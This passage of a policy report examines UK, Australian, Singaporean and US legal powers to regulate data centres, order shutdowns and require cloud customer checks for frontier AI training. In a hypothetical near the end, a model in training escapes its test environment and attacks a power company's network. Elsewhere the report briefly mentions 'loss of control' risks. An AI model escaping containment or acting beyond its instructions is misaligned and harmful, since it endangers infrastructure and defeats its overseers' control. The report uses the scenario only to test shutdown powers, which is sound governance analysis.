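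The allocation rounds also let the government seek commitments beyond what the law requires, because companies that want scarce capacity have a reason to offer them. Officials could favour applicants that promised to protect model weights to a high standard, then make the promise a licence condition. This would work only for new capacity, since MDDI does not generally intend to attach such commitments to existing data centres. Companies would also have to want to be in Singapore enough to accept the terms rather than build in a neighbouring country.

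## What powers do the United Kingdom and Australia have over data centres?

Singapore's foundational licence excludes data centres that companies run for their own use, and its government can issue emergency orders only when a service is threatened. A pending British bill would cover large own-use sites and let a minister give orders on national-security grounds. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act already lets the government give orders to companies and, in an extreme case, intervene directly in their computer systems. But the Act covers a data centre only if it serves certain kinds of customer.

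### The British bill and its timetable

The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical infrastructure in 2024, but this gave them no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would impose duties by making data-centre services an "essential service" under the 2018 cybersecurity regulations. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament. It is not yet law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

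The data-centre duties will not take effect at Royal Assent, because ministers must first make secondary legislation. Official papers from June set out plans for a phased start and a consultation on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). ComplianceHub.wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff, expects the bill to have little practical effect until around 2028.

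### Which British data centres the bill covers

The bill measures a site by its "rated IT load", which is similar to the critical IT load in Singapore's act. A data centre that serves other organisations is covered from 1 megawatt, and an own-use data centre from 10 megawatts.

If each AI chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, a 10-megawatt site can power about 7,000 chips, and a cluster of 50,000 chips needs about 70 megawatts. Any single British site large enough for a frontier training run would therefore be in scope, whether its operator rented out the chips or used them itself.

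The government told a committee of MPs in February that it had set the thresholds to cover the data centres whose disruption would do most harm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG similarly says that own-use sites have a higher threshold because the failure of a small one is less likely to affect services that many people rely on. But the test is based on size, so a developer could not avoid being covered by arguing that nobody outside the company would notice a breakdown.

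The own-use threshold applies only to a site that serves "solely" the computing needs of its owner. A developer that rented out spare chips would fall under the 1-megawatt threshold instead, and a subsidiary that ran a data centre for its parent's AI laboratory might too. Corporate structure makes no difference for a very large site, which exceeds both thresholds. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, bring data centres of any size into scope, according to a list of amendments from UK Parliament.

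The regime exempts the intelligence agencies' own data-centre services and services that handle secret or top-secret data for the government. It might therefore not cover a frontier training run on a classified government system.

### What operators would have to do

Ofcom would supervise data centres day to day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would share formal responsibility and write a code of practice. An operator would have three months to give Ofcom its name, address and contact details. The government's *Data centres* factsheet says that later regulations may add other information, so ministers could ask for more without a new act.

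Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the systems behind their service and keep it running. Gowling WLG notes that the requirements focus on the operator's own networks and systems. A colocation operator would therefore have to protect the building's controls, power and cooling, but not necessarily the chips that a tenant had installed. The cloud company that owned the chips would have its own duties as a digital service provider, overseen by the Information Commissioner.

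The operator would have to send Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, the same deadlines as the first two stages of reporting under NIS2. It would then have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them about it and keep them informed.

The duty also covers incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not, whereas under NIS2 reporting near misses is voluntary. A data-centre operator that removed intruders from its control systems before they reached a tenant's cluster might still have to report the incident. Secondary legislation will define what counts as significant.

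Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect sites, interview staff and order interim security measures. As introduced, the bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. Ofcom could also impose daily fines while a breach continued.

### The power to direct companies

A UK government factsheet explains why ministers want a power of direction. Hostile states have infiltrated networks in other countries to prepare for later attacks, and if this happened in Britain, the government could not legally order the affected companies to act.

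Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, including cloud companies and data-centre operators above the thresholds. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026), the Secretary of State could do this when there is a risk to national security or when action is needed in the interests of national security. A direction could require a company to manage its systems in a particular way, hand over information, or remove or modify goods and services.

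It is less clear whether the minister could order a company to switch machines off. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick moved an amendment that would have added a requirement to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities". Chadwick evidently thought the original list of requirements too narrow, but a court could still read an order to stop a service as an order about how to manage it.

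The minister could also demand information to decide whether a direction was needed, and send inspectors to check that a company had obeyed. The company might have to pay for the inspection, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 45*. As introduced, the bill set a maximum fine for disobedience of £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives companies a far stronger incentive to obey than Singapore's S$100,000 fine for ignoring a regulator's direction.

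Every direction must be necessary and proportionate. A UK Parliament memorandum on the bill confirms that a direction may respond to a prospective threat as well as an actual one. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* describes the bill's procedures for reviewing, changing and revoking directions and for parliamentary scrutiny. One speaker in committee wanted Parliament to oversee the powers at or near the time ministers used them, because of the possible cost to businesses.

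In August 2026 the UK government proposed separate directions about vendors, which could include a ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

### The proposed shutdown power

Some members of both houses of Parliament wanted an explicit power to shut down data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel told the Commons in June that there was "no big red button" for a data centre that endangered the public, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He argued that the power would protect against AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres.

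*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to report each use to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed a site or turned its systems off because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the measures or ordered compensation.

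However, this power would probably not have covered an ordinary training run. The minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system had already been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services, and a model still in training is normally available to neither. So a dangerous run could have continued until the model was released and had done some damage, even though Sobel wanted the government to be able to act on evidence that things would go wrong.

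In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords, calling the powers a "vital safety net" (IT Pro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed it abroad (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC).

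This is a good objection to a British switch for models that already run all over the world. It is weaker for a training run, which is in a known place and has not yet produced a model that anyone can copy. If the run were stopped, the developer could still start again in another country, but that would take time and a second large cluster.

A month later the government moved some way towards its critics. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against "loss of control" risks, where AI systems act beyond their instructions, including by identifying and reporting near misses. The government then tabled a new clause on AI. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion article, that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies,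 require developers to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith adds that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, even if it were based abroad. On this account, the clause reaches developers through the essential services that depend on them, so a developer with no such customers might fall outside it.

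### Which data centres the Australian act covers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including data storage or processing. This section describes the act as Parliament amended it in November 2024.

A data centre or cloud system is a critical asset if the provider uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve certain customers on a commercial basis, and knows that it does. These customers are Australian governments and their agencies, and companies responsible for critical assets in any sector, such as a power company or a hospital. Services to those companies count only if they involve "business critical data", which includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and the information needed to run the critical asset.

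The definition sets no threshold in megawatts, so a small data centre full of state government records is a critical asset, while a 200-megawatt cluster rented to a private AI developer normally is not. If the developer shares a building with government agencies, whether the site is a critical asset could depend on how a court measures "primarily", which might be by floor space, revenue or electricity.

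A data centre used only by its owner does not qualify under this definition because the owner sells no service. Since 2024, however, a storage system that a critical-infrastructure company runs for itself can count as part of the company's main asset if it holds business critical data and damage to it would put the main asset at risk. This covers a hospital's own server room but not an AI developer's training site.

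The Minister for Home Affairs can fill such gaps by privately declaring an individual asset critical. The asset must belong to one of the 11 sectors and be critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. There must also be a risk in making its status public.

### What Australian operators must do

Operators of critical data-storage assets must report where each asset is and how they run it to a government register that is not public. Investors with a stake of 10% or more must also disclose their interest and any control it gives them.

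Operators must also keep a written risk management programme that covers cyberattacks, disloyal or careless staff, supply chains, and physical and natural dangers. The board must approve an annual report on the programme. The government can order an operator to correct a serious deficiency in its programme if the deficiency creates a material risk to, for example, national security.

A cyber incident that seriously disrupts essential services must be reported within 12 hours to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency. Other incidents that affect the asset, including breaches of confidentiality, must be reported within 72 hours.

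### Australia's powers to give orders and intervene

Section 32 of the act lets the minister order a company to do something or not to do it. Three further powers, which the government calls a last resort, apply in serious incidents.

| Power | Trigger | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Security direction under section 32 | Risk of an act or omission, connected with a critical asset, that would be "prejudicial to security" | Adverse assessment of the company by the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO; negotiation in good faith first; no other law would do |
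| Order to supply information | Serious incident affecting a critical asset | The information must help with the response, and the demand must be proportionate |
| Order to take action | Serious incident, and a company unwilling or unable to deal with it | The order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
| Intervention by the Australian Signals Directorate | Serious cyber incident that an order to the company would not resolve | The prime minister and defence minister must agree; no counter-attack on those responsible |

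To qualify, an incident must have affected, or be likely to affect, the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and existing regulatory systems must be unable to provide a practical and effective response. The minister's authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can give a new one.

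Until 2024 all three last-resort powers required a cyber incident. Parliament then extended the two kinds of order to other hazards, such as fires and floods, but kept intervention only for cyber incidents. In an intervention, the directorate's staff can enter a company's systems, change or delete data, install software and disconnect computers. Someone who disobeys an order to take action can go to prison for up to two years.

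The home affairs department must report each year on how often the government has used these powers. No minister is publicly known to have issued a security direction or authorised any of the last-resort powers, so courts have not had to decide how far the powers go. When hackers forced the port operator DP World to shut container terminals in four Australian cities for about three days in November 2023, the company restored its own systems with official help.

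### A hypothetical order to stop a training run

Suppose a developer is training a model on 50,000 chips rented from a cloud company, which keeps them in a leased data centre hall. Advisers convince a minister that the finished model would help terrorists make biological weapons, but the developer refuses to stop. Nobody has broken into the data centre, and the training run is on schedule.

The British minister cannot currently use the bill because it is not law. The nearest alternative is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, and the need for regulations must be urgent, so a model that might help someone build a weapon months later would be a difficult case. No government used the power even during the Covid pandemic.

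Once clause 43 is in force, the minister could direct either the cloud company or the operator of the building, since both are regulated. The cloud company is the better target because it can suspend one customer. The building's operator may only be able to cut power to a whole hall, which would be harder to justify as proportionate. The developer may not be regulated unless it counts as a critical supplier.

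The minister must then show a risk to national security. British law does not define "national security", and judges usually give ministers wide latitude in judging this risk. A credible link between the model and biological weapons would probably be enough, but a fear that the model would put people out of work or spread bad medical advice probably would not, even though such a model might endanger the public in a broader sense.

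The harder question is whether the danger must concern the security of computer systems. If a threat to national security is enough, as the committee's description of the clause suggests, the minister could order the cloud company to suspend the run. The company would reply that Parliament was legislating about the security and resilience of network and information systems, and that its systems were working normally. It could point out that the government's examples are cyberattacks and that the government refused to create a shutdown power for dangerous AI. No court has ruled on this question, and the final wording of the bill could settle it either way.

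In Australia the minister would probably fail at an earlier stage, because a data centre that mainly serves a private AI developer is not a critical asset. The minister might be able to declare it critical privately, but the test is how much the country depends on the asset, and the minister's complaint is that the country would be safer if the asset stopped operating. A lawyer could argue that an asset with such power to harm national security is "critical" to it, though that stretches the meaning of the word.

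Even with a declaration, the last-resort powers require an incident that affects a critical asset, and a training run that proceeds as planned does not make any asset less available or reliable. A security direction requires no incident, but the act uses the definition of "security" from the law on ASIO, which covers particular threats such as espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence. The terrorists' later use of the model would be politically motivated violence, but it is doubtful that training the model would be an act prejudicial to security when the developer has no such intention. ASIO would also have to make an adverse assessment of the cloud company receiving the direction, even though that company may only have rented out its chips.

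The result would change if the model in training escaped its test environment and began to attack a power company's network. The British minister could then cite an attack on computer systems. In Australia the power company's network is a critical asset, and the last-resort orders can extend to other assets in the 11 sectors, including a data centre that is not itself critical. If the cloud company would not or could not stop the attack, the Australian minister could authorise an order to shut the cluster down. If that failed, the Australian Signals Directorate could disconnect the machines itself.

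Responding to a foreign state's attempt to steal the model would closely fit the purpose of the British power. The minister could order the cloud company to take the cluster off the internet while engineers removed the intruders. The Australian powers would still depend on whether the data centre was a critical asset. A private declaration would be easier to defend here than in the case of the dangerous run, because the minister would be protecting something valuable to the country. Such an order would not have to end the training in either country, since it could continue on the isolated machines.

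## Do these regimes make providers identify their customers?

None of the infrastructure regimes described so far requires a cloud company to verify its customers' identities. The United States came closest in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for providers of infrastructure as a service. The department relied on emergency powers over foreign threats, not critical infrastructure designation, and has not finalized the rules. Since November 2026, American export controls have required data centres abroad to check who owns their customers, but only to keep advanced computing away from companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

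### Whether a regulator could add the duty

A regulator may use its rule-making power only for the purposes lawmakers intended. Whether it could add KYC rules to an infrastructure regime therefore depends on how broadly the law defines that power and how closely customer checks relate to the law's aims.

Identity checks have some bearing on security, because a criminal who rents a server under a false name can use it to attack the provider's other customers, and a provider that knows its customers can keep a banned one from coming back. A regulator responsible for secure services could therefore argue for collecting names and payment details. Asking what a customer is training would be harder to justify, because the answer says little about whether the service is secure.

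| Regime | Aim of the duties | Who can add detail | Likely route to a general KYC duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Secure networks and systems | European Commission, by implementing regulation | New EU legislation, or national law for providers based in that state |
| US critical infrastructure sectors | Coordination and government help | Nobody, unless a separate statute allows it | Act of Congress, or emergency powers for foreign customers |
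| South Korea's infrastructure and network laws | Protection against attacks and outages | Government, by decree or notice | New statute |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Act | Secure and continuous service | IMDA, by licence condition or code of practice | Licence condition, open to challenge |
| British cyber security bill | Secure and resilient systems | Ministers, by regulation or code of practice | Regulation if tied to security, otherwise a new statute |
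| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Protection of critical assets | Minister, by rules on risk management | Probably a new statute |

The European Commission can specify technical requirements for the security measures in Article 21 of NIS2, but it can't add a new kind of duty. Article 21 deals with the provider's own systems, staff and suppliers, and Article 28 suggests that legislators did not expect it to cover customers as well. Article 28 requires domain name registries and the companies that sell domain names to collect each registrant's name, email address and telephone number. They must also publish their procedures for verifying the data, and answer within 72 hours when someone with a legitimate reason asks to see it. The Parliament and Council would hardly have needed a separate article if the general duty to manage risks already required companies to identify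 their customers.

EU lawmakers did have a particular reason to write an identification rule for domain owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the American proposal, summarises comments saying that police had found it harder to obtain domain owners' details since the EU's data-protection law took effect. The directive may therefore omit cloud customers only because nobody pressed for a rule about them. Even so, a court would be reluctant to read a duty to identify customers into the directive's general wording when the directive states that duty explicitly for domain owners.

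NIS2 sets minimum standards, so a member state could pass a law requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities if the checks improved cybersecurity. The requirement could apply only to companies with their main establishment in that state. A French law, for example, could not add to the NIS2 duties of a company that runs its European business from Dublin.

Singapore's regulator has the widest discretion, because it can attach "any conditions" to a licence. It could defend a requirement to identify customers as a security measure more easily than it could defend a condition on training runs. It would also have to choose the right licence holder, because a colocation operator that checked its customers would learn the name of the cloud company using its data centre, but not the developer renting the chips.

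In the United Kingdom, a minister could use clause 43 of the pending bill to demand customer information from a particular company when national security required it. The minister would get only what the company had already collected. Without a standing know-your-customer (KYC) duty to check identities in advance, that might not be much. Cloud companies told the US Commerce Department that they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, but gathered no uniform set of data before opening an account.

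### Executive Order 13984 and the emergency powers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (Executive Order 13984). The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and moved to other servers before investigators caught up. Some hackers bought access through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

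The order's main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (Department of Commerce, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2021). After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, a president can use the act, which underlies most American economic sanctions, to regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The president could therefore issue the order without a new statute and without deciding whether cloud computing was critical infrastructure.

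President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to AI. It told the department to require American providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make foreign resellers verify their customers too. The department published a single proposal covering both orders on 29 January 2024.

The emergency law limited the proposal to foreign customers. A cloud company would have had to verify and report a French developer, but not an American one training a larger model in the same data center. Executive Order 14110 separately required American developers to report to the government themselves.

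The American proposal defined infrastructure as a service broadly enough to include free trials, virtual machines that share a computer, and whole machines reserved for one customer. It would have covered a multi-year lease of a complete AI cluster, which fits the NIS2 definition of cloud computing less well. It excluded domain registration, whereas EU rules require checks on people who register domain names but not on cloud customers.

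Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies did not count as American providers under the proposal. A developer that signed with one might have escaped the identity checks unless the subsidiary qualified as a reseller.

### The customer-identification programme

A rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce would have required every American provider to have a written customer-identification programme suited to its size, products and risks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

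When a customer applied for an account, the provider would have had to find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. If they all were, the remaining rules would not have applied. From a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, an address, the locations from which the customer would use the service, payment details, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them too burdensome. The provider would then have had to verify the information, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The provider would have had to specify in its programme when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer's identity. It would have had to keep the records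 for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. This test makes it harder for a foreign owner to hide behind an American company. If a businesswoman in Dubai owns 30% of a Delaware company that rents AI chips, the provider has to verify her identity. But if five foreign investors own 20% each and an American manager runs the company, the provider can treat the customer as American unless one of the investors exercises substantial control.

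Providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers, which would have needed their own programmes. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would have had to certify to the department each year that their programmes were up to date.

A provider could have avoided most of this by applying for an exemption and showing that it ran a good programme for detecting abuse, for example by watching for suspicious account activity and closing accounts when necessary. An exempt provider would still have had to report a foreign customer's large AI training run.

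### Reports on training runs and orders to cut customers off

A provider would have had to report a covered transaction within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A transaction was covered if it could result in a foreign person training a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Being aware that such a transaction was highly probable counted as knowing about it, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

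The proposal contained no compute threshold. The department planned to define the models in later notices, which could refer to the number of training operations. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment submitted to the department before the proposal appeared, reports that Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations as an initial figure.

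The report would have identified the customer and its owners, and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, information on training practices, and the measures protecting the model's weights. The provider would also have had to disclose any security breach in the previous four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code. The department could have asked follow-up questions, which the provider would have had 15 days to answer. No infrastructure regime in the six jurisdictions gives a government such direct information about a particular training run.

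In one of the proposal's examples, an American company trained a model for a foreign customer on machines in somebody else's data centre. The company had to report, not the data centre's owner. In another, an American cloud company invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in computing credits. The deal was covered once the investor had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits for a large model. The second example matters because cloud companies often finance developers that rent from them.

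The developer did not need permission and could continue training after the report. The proposal let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a particular country, but only with reasonable grounds to conclude that they were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. A foreign developer that trained a dangerous model but had never hacked anyone would not have met that test.

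The power was also slow, since providers did not have to carry out such a measure until 180 days after the decision, and a cluster of 50,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The department might have been more effective using another clause, which let it review a provider's transactions under its existing procedure for information technology deals. That procedure allows it to prohibit some transactions.

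The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A provider that failed to report a $400 million training contract could have faced a penalty of $800 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of $1 million or up to 20 years in prison. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the government enforces most of its sanctions with the same penalties.

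### The industry's objections

The department had asked for views in 2021 and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, but some thought skilled hackers would get around any check. Others warned about costs, conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, and foreign customers moving to non-American clouds if the US government could cut them off.

The department responded by letting each provider design its own programme and by offering the exemption. It modelled the restrictions partly on the Treasury's sanctions procedures, and said it would weigh the competitive harm to American providers before imposing any. On privacy, it thought the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. Its answer on effectiveness was weaker, and it admitted that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

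The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm companies, internet users' privacy and, in the end, national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but predicted that the proposed methods would be ineffective.

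The argument about evasion is much stronger for hacking than for frontier training. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon and can pay with a stolen card. A developer that wants tens of thousands of chips for two months has to negotiate an expensive contract, and the provider will want to know who is paying.

The cost estimate also looks different for AI training. The department expected the whole rule to cost industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate started from 25 providers, while the high one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most did not resell cloud services.

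The cost estimate allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time for each new account, costing $39. Even the high estimate assumed only 1,000 such accounts per company each year, which seems low for the largest clouds. A company that opened a million foreign accounts a year and checked them all by hand would spend about $39 million on the checks. But few customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run, so a rule limited to them would cost very little even if each check took a week.

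### The status of the 2024 proposal

AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. That revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, so the Commerce Department could still finalize the identity-check requirements. It would need a new order or other legal authority to bring back the training reports.

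### What export controls now demand

American export controls were written for chips shipped abroad. In 2023, Heim and Egan noted that these controls did not stop a Chinese company from using the same chips through a cloud service. The Commerce Department has since begun to close this gap by setting conditions on the sale and use of the chips.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials decide on applications to export certain chips to China. It requires the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely. In May, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company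 receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this licence requirement to November 2023. The requirement applies to companies that obtain chips, not to those that only rent time on them.

Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in those countries. The bureau stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third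 countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so about 750 such chips reach the threshold. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Operators must add up computing across data centres that are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites.

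A Malaysian operator renting 1,000 of these chips to an Indonesian firm would need a licence if it knew that the firm's parent company was in Shenzhen, even if it had bought the chips for local customers. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

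The United States can enforce these checks abroad because data centre operators all over the world want American chips. An operator in Singapore may have to investigate its customers' owners to satisfy the US government, although no Singaporean infrastructure law requires it to.

However, the checks are designed to establish where a customer is from rather than to oversee frontier training. Once an operator knows that a large customer is British, Emirati or American, the rule gives it no reason to ask about the model. The rule also concerns data centres outside the United States. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have made providers report a foreign customer's large training run even if the customer came from a friendly country and trained the model in the United States.

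### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the most powerful AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked the idea out in detail a few days before Executive Order 14110. Its scheme would apply to very few customers but examine each more thoroughly than the 2024 proposal would.

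Heim and Egan would set a compute threshold at roughly the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the most capable models. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. In a later comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point.

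A customer above the threshold would have to provide:

- proof of incorporation, its registered address, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of its key staff and beneficial owners, again using the 25% test
- a general description of what it wanted the computing for, and details of anyone to whom it would sublet it

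The provider would check these against official registries. It could usually do so before training began, because a customer that wants thousands of chips has to reserve them in advance. For customers whose needs grow over time, the provider would convert the chip-hours on their bills into operations and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer using 50,000 chips would trigger the first warning after about 29 days and the second after about 46, leaving 12 days to finish the checks. If the customer reached the threshold without passing them, the provider would cut off access.

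This count would include some customers who had not trained a frontier model, because experiments also add to the total. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total compute use could be two to four times that of the final training run. The basic check needs only billing records. How much else a provider could learn about a customer's work is a separate technical problem.

Providers would keep records on all customers above the threshold but report only "high-risk" ones to the government. Signs of high risk include being on an American sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for much more computing than today's leading models need. The government would therefore not hear about a well-known American developer training a model of the usual frontier size. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report every large foreign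 run but no domestic ones. To learn about all frontier training, a government would have to cover domestic customers and require a report on every run above the threshold.

The scheme would strengthen the government's power to intervene by letting a new unit in the Commerce Department direct a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. Those rules would depend on other laws. If Congress made safety standards compulsory, for instance, a provider could, before switching on the cluster, ask for confirmation that the customer met them.

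Egan and Heim expect some customers to split their work between several providers so that no provider sees the full amount. They suggest that providers compare customer lists using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists have in common. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim want the authorities to publish guidance first. They also propose that cloud companies tell the government every six months how much computing they have sold to each region. A sudden rise in purchases just below the threshold could reveal customers who were splitting their orders.

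They opposed a general ban on Chinese cloud customers, which a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have imposed. They argued that a ban would cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own alternatives, and that a cloud service, unlike a chip already sold, can be switched off at any time if a customer becomes dangerous. They recommended barring only blacklisted organisations from computing above the threshold. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence for large customers from China whether or not they are blacklisted.

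The weakest part of the plan is its choice of legal authority. It would have Commerce build on Executive Order 13984, with a new order if necessary to reach developers that use their own computers. But an order based on emergency powers over foreign threats could not easily require Amazon to check an American customer, so a scheme covering all frontier developers would probably need an act of Congress.

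### What banks' experience suggests

American banks have had to identify customers and report suspicious activity for decades. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide to comply with financial-crime rules in 2022. FinCEN, the agency that enforces these rules in the United States, had a budget of $229 million for 2024.

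The evidence on what these rules cost is better than the evidence on how much crime they prevent. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The penalty plainly changed what banks did, but the increase does not show how many money launderers were caught. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers also began dividing their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, which Congress eventually made a crime.

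Banks' monitoring costs would not apply to frontier training, because banks monitor millions of customers and a cloud company would have to examine perhaps a few dozen. A training run is also harder to split up to avoid scrutiny than a transaction is, since developers prefer their chips in one closely connected cluster, while $30,000 is worth just as much in four deposits. Shell companies could cause similar trouble in both industries. FinCEN struggled with them for years before it introduced a rule requiring companies to disclose their owners.

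Banking regulators also have international support that cloud regulators lack. The Financial Action Task Force publishes common standards and names countries that fail to apply them. In addition, 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. A developer that wanted to avoid American checks on its cloud account could look for a provider in a country that requires none.

Enforcement history is probably the most useful part of the comparison. Microsoft and Amazon already know who OpenAI and Anthropic are, so identity checks matter more when an unfamiliar company asks for tens of thousands of chips. A provider that stands to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the contract has a reason not to look too closely at who owns the customer. A penalty of twice the contract's value, as in the 2024 proposal, would give the provider a financial incentive to check.

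## Could a provider tell that a customer is training a frontier model?

A cloud company could probably recognise a frontier training run, even if it knows only who the customer is and not what they are computing, because such a run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy in an unusual pattern for weeks. Judging how capable the resulting model will be is much harder, especially as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

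### What the provider can see

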